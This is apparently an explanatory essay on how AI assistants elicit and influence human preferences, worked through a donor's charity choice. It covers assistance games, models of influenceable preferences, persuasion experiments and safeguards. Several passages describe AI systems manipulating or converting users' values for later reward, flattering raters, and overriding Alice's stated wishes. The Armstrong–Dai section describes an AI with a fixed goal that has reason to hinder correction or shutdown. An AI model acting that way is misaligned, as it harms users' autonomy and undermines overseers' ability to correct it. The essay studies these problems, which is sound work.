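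One of Dong and colleagues' four tasks resembles the donor's problem. The model sees a traveller's choices from five earlier sets of flights and must predict which of three new flights they will prefer. Another task tests whether the model responds to the stakes, by making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. Across all tasks and penalties for asking a question, the method matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand. But someone still has to set the penalty, and they would have to guess the right one for an impatient donor.

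Users can also correct an AI after it acts. If the donor can reply "no, I'd rather fund the nets", recommending the food bank is also a way of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) presents a method, REVOIR, that accounts for such corrections. When simulated users could easily correct answers to ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

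In a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were poor at judging when to ask and generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased.

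These results are encouraging for people who know what they want but haven't said it. The users were language models with a definite intent, so the tests provide little evidence about a donor who doesn't have one. They do support treating a recommendation differently from a payment. The AI can suggest the food bank early because the donor can easily say no, but it should ask before it transfers the money.

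Earlier work left the choice of questions to the model. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), models interviewed people in free-form language. This sometimes captured preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than having people label examples or write instructions. The paper suggested adding explicit estimates of uncertainty, which is roughly what the 2026 methods do.

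The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on office interruptions, which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. The AI should ask the donor about nearness before it spends an hour researching local charities.

### Who loses when the AI doesn't ask

An AI that helps many people may decide not to ask because most of them want the same thing. Suppose nine in ten donors have Profile 1. A perfect question then improves the recommendation by only 0.016 on average. If the burden of asking is 0.02, the AI will never ask, and every donor with Profile 2 will get a recommendation 0.16 worse than the best one for them.

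*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this problem with two groups that have opposite tastes, though each person departs from their group's taste on some features. For each feature, the AI can ask the person or guess from what it knows about the groups. Each question is as bad for the person as one wrong guess. If one group is large enough, or if people vary so much that the AI can learn little about a person's other tastes from one answer, asking nothing gives the best average result but systematically fails the smaller group.

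They also used real data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The program had to work out which two each person liked best, and each question was penalized 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the best average result. When the researchers gave more weight to the users with the worst results, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, one for every kind of sushi. But giving those users more weight doesn't always justify more questions. In the theoretical model, where the penalty for each question was larger, the best number eventually fell back to zero as that weight increased.

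Park and colleagues assume that people know their own tastes and that questions burden everyone equally. Questions may be more useful for donors with unusual values, but also harder for them to answer because they have fewer familiar examples to draw on.

### Assistance games

The AI and the donor can each adapt to what the other does, so their conversation is more than a question followed by a decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) developed the assistance game to model this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the game, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without anyone programming in those aims.

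In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

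Someone working alone would make two staples, but the robot would take that as a strong preference for staples. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it can misread someone who is trying to teach. For example, a donor might mention a gift to each charity mainly to show the AI that they care about both.

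Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that once the robot can't learn anything more, it does best by acting on the average of the reward functions it considers possible. In the donor example, with even odds, that again means choosing the food bank.

By definition, the person in this game knows the reward function from the start, and it never changes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used that knowledge to make the game exponentially easier to solve. Their shortcut would not apply to a donor who is still working out what they want.

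### When the person is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know their own preferences. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines or "one-armed bandits", a person faces several machines and doesn't know how often each one pays out.

1. The person suggests a machine, based on the payouts so far.
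2. The AI sees the suggestion and plays that machine or a different one.
3. The person sees the payout. The AI doesn't.

For a donor who gives every year, each machine could be a charity, and the payout could be whether the donor is pleased with the result.

If the person already knows the best machine and only occasionally makes mistakes, the AI can safely play whichever machine they suggest most often. This rule can fail badly if the person is still learning. Suppose the donor's first gift to the nets charity falls in a bad year, so they turn to the food bank. The AI concludes that they prefer the food bank and chooses it every year, so the donor never sees another report from the nets charity. Chan and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a person who always suggests the machine with the best record so far can get stuck on a worse machine permanently.

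The AI can prevent this by playing every machine occasionally, though less and less often, so that the person tries them all. In the other rounds, it plays the machine the person has suggested most, which smooths out their erratic choices. If the person suggests the machine with the best average record more often than any other, the share of rounds spent on worse machines falls towards zero.

People who learn well alone don't always make the best partners for an AI. Someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same slot machine after a payout and a different one after a miss. Alone, they never settle on the best machine. But the AI can work out from each suggestion whether the last play paid out, so in theory the pair can do as well as the best possible player who sees every payout.

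Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner playing four machines for 50 rounds. Each play paid 1 or 0. The table shows the average change in total payout when an AI joined in.

| How the simulated person learns | AI models their learning correctly | AI assumes they know the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually suggests the machine with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
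| Suggests machines in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An AI that assumed the person already knew their preferences did harm in four cases out of five. Even an AI with a correct model of how the person learns slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which the paper attributes to imperfect training. An AI with the wrong model of learning could also do harm, so the AI needs to know how the person learns, not just that they are learning.

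In another version, the AI had to either play a machine itself or let the person play each round. It learned to try the machines for the person's benefit, watch which ones they chose, and then play the apparent favourite. Similarly, the donor might try both charities for a while, then choose freely between them before the AI automates anything.

However, the slot machines have fixed payout rates that the person has to discover. This suits a donor who doesn't yet know how satisfying each kind of giving will be, but not one whose values change because of what the AI has them try. An AI that picks a donor's experiences has some power to cause such changes. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of a charity's work, since a donor could find a charity with cheerful reports more satisfying than one that saves more lives.

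### Solving larger games

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only when the robot had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person knows which house they want, but the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work.

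A standard training method failed because the assistant had to learn to guess what house the person wanted and to build it at the same time. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. A neural network predicts the house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to build. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179.

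Real people rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove other wrong ones. These results are good evidence that an assistant can cope with a vast number of possible goals. But each participant had a complete goal that specified every block, whereas the donor has only three options and an unfinished idea of what makes one good. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way but haven't yet done so.

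*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated games where the person's preference can change from round to round. Over enough rounds, the person and the AI together earn on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and typical games may go much better.

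The guarantee allows preferences to change, but not in response to anything the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning is fundamentally limited if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. The donor's preferences may well respond to the AI's questions, even though the donor isn't an adversary, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover someone who can't say which of two options they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses incomplete preferences, but its analysis of the assistance game begins with a person who can compare every pair of options.

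### An AI that settles for a blend

Stuart Armstrong has suggested that when nobody can say which version of a person's values is right, an AI could pursue a mixture of the candidates. Wei Dai objected that if the mixture is the AI's fixed goal, the AI has no reason to help the person work out what they value, and has some reason to hinder them. Once the person has worked it out, their goal will differ from the AI's, and they will want to change the AI or switch it off.

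In the donor example, an AI whose goal is an equal blend of the two profiles scores the food bank at 0.615 and the nets at 0.595, and these scores don't change when the donor learns something about themselves. If the donor's answer is equally likely to favour either charity, following that answer gives an average blended score of 0.605, so asking is worth −0.01 compared with choosing the food bank immediately. An AI that is instead unsure which profile is right would also choose the food bank if it had to act now, but it values a perfect answer at +0.06.

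Armstrong replied that some of the fuzziness in people's values isn't uncertainty, because it would remain even if an AI knew everything about the universe and the human brain. Waiting for a final answer would therefore be pointless. He meant the blend to prevent the disaster that could follow from pursuing a single wrong candidate too hard, while he looked for better ways to work out people's actual values. He accepted that the blend would waste some resources, but thought the loss tolerable if people value extra resources less as they get more.

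Dai answered that a blend could still waste an enormous amount unless people could reliably shut the AI down before it used up too many resources. In that case, people's safety would depend mostly on their ability to shut it down. This seems right, because a blend limits the damage from a wrong guess but doesn't make the AI open to correction.

Treating the blend as a belief, as assistance games do, is a better but incomplete answer. Suppose the AI's odds for Profile 2 are 600 to 1 and the donor announces that they have decided nearness matters less than they thought. If the AI treats the announcement as further evidence that is 80% reliable, the odds fall only to 150 to 1, and it keeps recommending the food bank. But the donor was setting a new weight, not reporting an old one, so the AI needs a rule that such a decision replaces its estimate.

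### Acting before the question is settled

The donor may run out of patience or time before the AI learns how much weight they give to nearness. The AI should then first look for an option that does well under both profiles. None of the three charities comes first under both, but a charity that scored 0.7 on all four criteria would total 0.7 whatever the weights, which beats the nets under Profile 1 and the food bank under Profile 2. Spending an hour looking for such a charity could be more useful than asking another question about nearness.

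If no such charity turns up, the donor can start small. They might give 500 dollars to each charity now, keep the other 9,000 and see how they feel when the first reports arrive. If their reaction points to the right charity for them 80% of the time, the expected score for the whole 10,000 dollars is about 0.643, compared with 0.615 for giving everything to the food bank today. The advantage disappears if waiting makes the remaining money more than about 5% less effective, which could happen if the nets have to arrive before the rainy season. The donor usually can't get a gift back, so the first gifts should be small, and a monthly payment should be easy to cancel.

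A donor who has to give everything now can split the money. In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice is than the best choice under the profile that turns out to be right. If the donor gives a share x to the nets, the regret is 0.12(1 − x) under Profile 1 and 0.16x under Profile 2. These regrets are equal when x is 3/7, which means giving about $4,286 to the nets and $5,714 to the food bank.

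| Gift | Regret under Profile 1 | Regret under Profile 2 | Average score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the nets | 0 | 0.16 | 0.595 |
| All to the food bank | 0.12 | 0 | 0.615 |
| 3/7 to the nets, 4/7 to the food bank | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.606 |

The split limits the worst regret to about 0.07 but lowers the average score by about 0.009, so a donor who cares only about the average shouldn't split. The method assumes that each dollar to a charity does as much good as the last, and it still requires comparing scores between profiles. If the scores under Profile 1 were twice as large, the same method would send 60% to the nets.

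The donor may prefer to let the AI decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of decision to an AI whose values differ from one's own, if the AI is better informed or has access to better options. Delegating every possible decision, however, requires almost perfect agreement about values. Suppose the donor's weight for nearness is 0.2 but the AI thinks it is 0.25. Both weights put the nets first, so the donor loses nothing by letting the AI choose among these three charities. But the two weights rank some other pairs of charities differently, so if the AI made all the donor's future gifts, it would eventually make some that the donor wouldn't have chosen.

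## Helping without choosing the person's values

Research on preference construction suggests that the donor may form a weight for nearness while answering the AI's questions. If so, the questions help create the weight that the AI has so far mostly tried to estimate.

### One donor, three conversations

If the donor hasn't decided how much weight to give any of their criteria, small decisions by the AI could lead them to any of the three charities, even if everything it says is true.

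The AI might ask about the criteria in the order the donor mentioned them. It asks about nearness first, and the donor, who has nothing to weigh it against yet, says it matters a great deal. When the AI asks about effect per dollar ten minutes later, the donor adjusts their answer to fit the first one. They end up with Profile 2 and choose the food bank.

Or the AI might explain the trade-off with an example that compares a child who catches malaria because they have no net with a family in town whose cupboard is a little emptier than usual. Favouring people nearby now seems petty to the donor, who settles on Profile 1 and chooses the nets. An example about an elderly neighbour who skips meals could easily have had the opposite effect.

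Or the donor might say they feel torn, and the AI might point out that research can help people who haven't been born yet, which could settle the choice. The donor has never thought about this but likes the idea. They give it a fifth of the total weight and split the rest in the same proportions as Profile 1. If the research fund scores 1 on the new criterion and the others score 0, the fund comes first with 0.56, ahead of the nets with 0.54 and the food bank with 0.45.

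In each case the donor could explain the choice by criteria they sincerely hold, and would have no reason to suspect that another conversation would have led them to a different one. The AI has to start with some criterion and illustrate it somehow, so it can't solve this problem by staying neutral.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model of this problem, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

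- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ (theta), which include any beliefs and moods that affect their judgement as well as their preferences
- the AI's possible actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each new state of the world and each new cognitive state after an action
- a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

In an ordinary model, the AI tries to maximise the sum of the rewards over time. When the person's values, θ, can change, this sum has no definite value until someone decides which θ to use to evaluate each step. A person may judge an action differently before and after it changes them, and may also have opinions about what the AI should do when they are in a different state of mind.

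Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy, or plan of action, is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They say that an AI influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

### Eight objectives for one donor

Suppose the donor gives once a year for 20 years and starts with Profile 2. Each year, the AI can send the usual gift to the food bank without comment, and the donor will have Profile 2 the next year. Or it can send the money to the nets and show the donor moving reports about the children who sleep under them, and the donor will have Profile 1 the next year. The choice is normatively ambiguous because Profile 1 favours giving to the nets every year, while Profile 2 favours giving to the food bank every year.

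Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue. The totals below add up the scores for 20 gifts.

| Objective | Whose view counts | Nets every year | Food bank every year | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The donor's view at the time of each gift | 13.43 | 13.40 | Nets |
| Final reward | The donor's view at the end | 13.60 | 13.40 | Nets |
| Initial reward | The donor's view at the start | 10.20 | 13.40 | Food bank |
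| Natural shifts reward | The view the donor would have had each year without the AI | 10.20 | 13.40 | Food bank |
| Constrained real-time reward | The donor's view at the time, which the AI must not alter | Forbidden | 13.40 | Food bank |
| Myopic reward | The donor's current view, with no thought for later years | 0.51 this year | 0.67 this year | Food bank |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designer considers correct | 13.60 or 10.20 | 11.20 or 13.40 | Depends on the designer |
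| ParetoUD | Every view the donor could reach, none of which may find the AI worse than inaction | Forbidden | Allowed | Food bank |

**Real-time reward** rewards the AI for converting the donor, even though it seems respectful. In the first year the donor still has Profile 2, so the nets score 0.16 less than the food bank. After that the donor has Profile 1 and scores the nets at 0.68, which is 0.01 more than the food bank scored under Profile 2. These yearly gains make up for the first-year loss after 17 years. An AI that plans 20 years ahead will therefore convert the donor, while one that plans ten years ahead won't.

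Carroll and colleagues prove something similar for a class of cases with two reward functions and a one-way change. An AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if it brings a lasting improvement in the average score. In the donor's case, the improvement of 0.01 comes from comparing scores between profiles and would disappear if the scores under Profile 2 were 2% higher, so it doesn't mean the donor is better off.

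**Final reward** is worse because it ignores the donor's original view. The AI would change that view even if there were only one gift to make. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots with human feedback resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They suggest this could explain why chatbots flatter people. An AI trained on donors' ratings at the end of each conversation could similarly learn to leave them pleased with whatever it recommended.

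**Initial reward** protects the donor from conversion but can also hold them to their earlier values. Suppose they visit a malaria clinic in the fifth year and come home with Profile 1. The AI keeps paying the food bank, which in this example returns them to Profile 2. If the AI had first learned their values just after the visit, it would have sent them reports every year to keep them at Profile 1.

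Optimizing for a person's initial reward doesn't even stop an AI from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is miserable.

**Natural shifts reward** takes the clinic visit into account if the visit would have happened anyway. But it doesn't let the AI help the donor reach a better view than they would have reached alone. It also leads the AI to push Derek into poetry. **Constrained real-time reward** forbids all influence, so it rules out helpful explanations as well as manipulation.

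Myopic reward, which counts only immediate results, removes an AI's incentive to change a person's values for later gain, but not its incentive to influence them for immediate gain. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but reduces the person's trust later. An AI that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, but it also has more to gain from slowly changing people, so no planning period is safe in every case.

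With privileged reward, the designer has to decide which profile is correct, even though the AI was supposed to leave that decision to the donor.

**ParetoUD** (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows the AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every view the donor could reach. The AI also has to pick a policy that it can't improve for one view without making it worse for another. The nets score below the food bank under Profile 2, so the AI can't switch the gift to them. It could still switch to the previous section's hypothetical charity, which scores 0.7 on every criterion, because that charity beats the food bank under both profiles.

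This is probably the best of the eight for a cautious AI, but it treats inaction as a neutral starting point. The donor may have Profile 2 only because the food bank collects outside their supermarket, and that influence remains if the AI does nothing.

### The same numbers with different stories

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can distinguish good influence from bad. They compare two examples with identical numbers. In one, an AI can show Bob material that turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he will then want more of it. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa when she is tired, and she will then want more nudges. Influencing Bob this way seems clearly wrong, but nudging Diana may be fine.

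The table would be the same whether the AI was educating the donor or manipulating them. It is educating them if the reports are accurate and representative and the donor had never learned what nets do, but manipulating them if it chose the reports because they make people cry.

The model could include whatever makes the difference, such as whether the reports are representative. Carroll and colleagues accept that missing information is part of the problem, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice. Their model also has no direct way to express a wish about the change itself, such as the donor's wish to be less swayed by distance.

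### When someone tells an AI to persuade

The best evidence on how much an AI can change people's views comes from experiments in which researchers told the AI to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

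| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It averaged 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

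In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The researchers had told the AI to share concrete facts about what donations achieve. A helpful adviser would give this donor the same kind of facts about the nets, so the donor can't tell from a message's content alone whether it is meant to help or to persuade.

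Several of the same researchers report sizeable effects on political behaviour, as well as on attitudes, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Fading wouldn't help a donor who gives away all $10,000 on the day of the conversation. But people may think harder about $10,000 than about £1, and the experiment tested whether people would give to one charity, not which of three they would choose.

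### When nobody tells it to

The donor's AI has no instruction to favour a charity. Any steering would come from the order, examples and suggestions it chooses, and there is less evidence about that kind of steering.

The closest experiments use assistants with a hidden slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

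*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that people who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the AI's. The donor who took up the idea of helping future people similarly judged a reason the AI had supplied instead of looking for one of their own.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested chatbots that discussed defence spending from the standpoint of particular values without telling people so. The chatbots shifted people's attitudes, but could backfire when their values clashed with a person's own. People generally trusted the chatbots and often treated them as neutral aides.

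These experiments show that a slant can affect people who don't know about it. But the researchers introduced the slant themselves, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant has one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift political views, and cite a preprint by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that nobody had prompted to persuade. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that selective facts, embedded assumptions and emphasis can add up to considerable influence, but it is a research agenda, not an experiment.

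Unintended steering is probably weaker than deliberate persuasion in any one conversation, but even weak steering can change the choice of a donor who is close to undecided. Raising the weight of nearness from 0.28 to 0.29 is enough to send the money to the food bank instead of the nets.

### What makes a change acceptable

If the AI can't avoid influencing a person's values, it needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. One candidate is endorsement in hindsight, which accepts a change if the person is glad of it afterwards. People often judge teachers this way. But this standard has the same flaw as final reward, because a successful manipulator also leaves people satisfied.

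Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. But the AI's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly content.

We also can't use the donor's later endorsement to choose between the three conversations at the start of this section, since the donor would probably endorse the result of each. People will even defend choices they never made, an effect called choice blindness. A stricter test would be whether the donor still endorses the result after the AI explains how it influenced them. This would rule out methods that work only in secret, but few donors would object to learning that the AI had asked about nearness first.

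Another candidate is **idealised reflection**, in which the AI aims at what the person would want under better conditions. The best-known version in AI alignment is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. In his proposal, the AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He had humanity as a whole in mind, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the idea also applies to one person. Some philosophers had earlier proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, someone fully informed, impartial and calm.

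This standard handles Alice's case well, since a better-informed Alice would presumably not want the AI to soothe her worries away. But nobody can put a real person into the ideal state and ask them what they want, so the AI has to guess what they would say.

There is also no single way to idealise someone. A version of the donor who knew more about malaria might choose the nets, while one who had spent more time with their neighbours might choose the food bank, and both would know more than the actual donor. The result could also depend on what they learned first, which raises the problem of order again. Making the donor "more like the person they wish to be" doesn't settle the choice either, because they may have several such wishes.

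An AI can still make limited use of the idea. If every reasonable way of informing the donor leads to the same answer, the AI can rely on that answer. Otherwise, it should say that the answers differ instead of choosing the idealised version of the donor it finds most convincing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to serve as the target for a general assistant. They propose that an AI instead follow norms suited to its role. A general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. An AI with a narrower job would follow standards specific to that job.

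For a charity adviser, such norms might include giving representative facts, saying which suggestions are its own, accepting no payment from charities, and not pressuring a donor who hesitates. The AI can follow all of these before the donor has any settled preferences, which is a major advantage over the other two standards.

The norms don't specify which charity is best, but even a reasonable norm can favour one. Requiring advisers to always mention effect per dollar would help the nets, while requiring them to begin with the client's own words would help the food bank. People who run local and international charities would probably disagree about which rule to adopt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to settle such questions by agreement, and they present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument.

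Role norms seem the best main standard for this donor because they govern the part of the process that the AI controls. Hindsight and idealisation are more useful as checks. If the donor regrets the gift, or would have changed their mind after learning one more fact, the AI has reason to think it did something wrong.

### Safeguards against steering

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning could protect people from an AI instructed to persuade them. Before the conversation, the researchers warned some people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present information selectively. Across two studies with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. One measure in the first study was which of two housing organisations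 should receive $100.

Adding to the warnings which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference, and the warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British adults. Without any disclosure, a chatbot shifted people's support for a policy by 12.6 points. Prominently labeling the content as AI-generated made no real difference (13.1 points), perhaps because nearly everyone already knew. When the label also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The instructions included an order to hide the aim, so it's unclear which part of the disclosure reduced the shift.

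The donor's AI has no secret instructions to reveal, but it could truthfully give a version of the general warning, since its examples may be selective even though nobody intended this. We don't know whether that would reduce unintended steering, because both experiments tested deliberate persuasion on political topics. A warning might also lead the donor to discount something true and important, such as how much more good the nets do per dollar.

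Shorter messages might help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the AI's messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points. People also felt they had learned less, so an AI that keeps its messages short should let the donor ask for more detail.

Neither of the disclosure experiments tested the next four safeguards. The case for them rests mainly on how the steering would happen.

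The AI can choose at random which criterion to raise first. This stops it from pushing thousands of donors in the same direction, but doesn't protect an individual donor, who still hears one criterion first. For one donor, the AI can go through the criteria again a few days later in the opposite order. If the weight of nearness crosses 2/7, the order may have decided the result, and the AI should tell the donor.

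If the AI describes a child with malaria, it should also describe, in similar detail, a neighbour who skips meals. But even a balanced pair of examples can steer the person. These two present the decision as a choice between helping people nearby and helping people far away, and leave out the research fund.

The AI can keep a record of which criteria the donor raised and which it suggested, then show how the ranking changes without its own suggestions. The donor who took up the idea of helping future people would see that the research fund comes first with that criterion and last without it. They can still keep the criterion, knowing how much the ranking depends on it. But a criterion isn't less important just because the AI mentioned it first. Effect per dollar, for example, was also missing from the donor's first request.

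The AI can leave a matter open by telling a donor that they don't have to decide how much nearness counts. It can record "undecided" instead of a number, and the donor can make a small gift or wait. This prevents the AI from turning a passing answer into a permanent weight. But if the donor already has a standing order to a food bank, the food bank will keep getting the money while the matter is open, and the AI should point that out.

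## Judging whether the result is the person's own

Suppose the donor ends the conversation with a weight of 0.35 for nearness and gives the $10,000 to the food bank. The donor had not settled on a weight before the AI started asking, so we can't judge the AI by how close its estimate came to an earlier one. Their later behaviour isn't an independent check either, because the conversation may have shaped that too.

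Without an answer key, researchers can check whether the weights predict the person's new choices, whether the person gives the same answers later, whether they approve of the result, and whether they can pick out the right option without help.

### Predicting new choices

The AI can set some comparisons aside, predict the donor's answers from the weights it has learned, and count how many it gets right. The count depends heavily on which comparisons it sets aside. Profiles 1 and 2 both rank the nets and the food bank above the research fund, so an AI with the wrong profile would still get two of the three pairs right.

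A better test uses pairs on which the profiles disagree. Take two charities with equal evidence and overhead, one far away with a nearness score of 0 and one in town with a score of 1. If the distant charity's lead in effect per dollar is more than 0.4, a donor with Profile 1 should choose it and a donor with Profile 2 should choose the one in town. If the lead is less than 0.4, both donors should choose the one in town, so the choice can't be used to tell which profile is right.

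Counting correct predictions also ignores how strongly the person prefers one option. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on people's choices between chatbot answers after swapping some of the labels, so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller of two models, and about 33% for the larger.

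The donor example shows why. With Profile 1 and β = 10, the donor picks the nets over the food bank 77% of the time. If someone switched a random 30% of those answers to the other charity, the nets would still be chosen 61% of the time, so the AI would still name the right charity. But it would estimate the nets' lead at 0.04 instead of 0.12, and might wrongly conclude that the donor hardly minds which charity gets the money.

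Swaps did the most damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs, which are also the pairs a hesitant donor is most likely to get wrong. With half of all labels swapped at random, the scores contained no information about what people wanted, and using them to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. The chosen answers' scores still rose as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

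Accurate prediction also doesn't show that a choice was good. An AI that has learned how the donor responds to leaflets will correctly predict their response to the next one, even if that response is a poor choice.

### Asking the same question again

If the donor's answers change from week to week, the AI can't treat any one answer as the donor's settled view. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with a serious moral choice. Participants saw pairs of invented patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited.

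Each person could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. Boerstler and colleagues analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched their most frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50%. In the second study, it was above 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and 86 to 88% for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

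Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the controversial pairs, people took an average of one to five seconds longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. Some may have been indifferent, in which case changing their answer would be reasonable.

This is a problem for an AI that asks about close calls because they reveal the most about a person's trade-offs. Those are the questions people answer least consistently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends considering how much a person's answers are likely to vary before letting a program choose the questions.

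Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Two different people | 75% | 73% |
| An imaginary person who always follows the same rules, two sessions | 88% | 89% |

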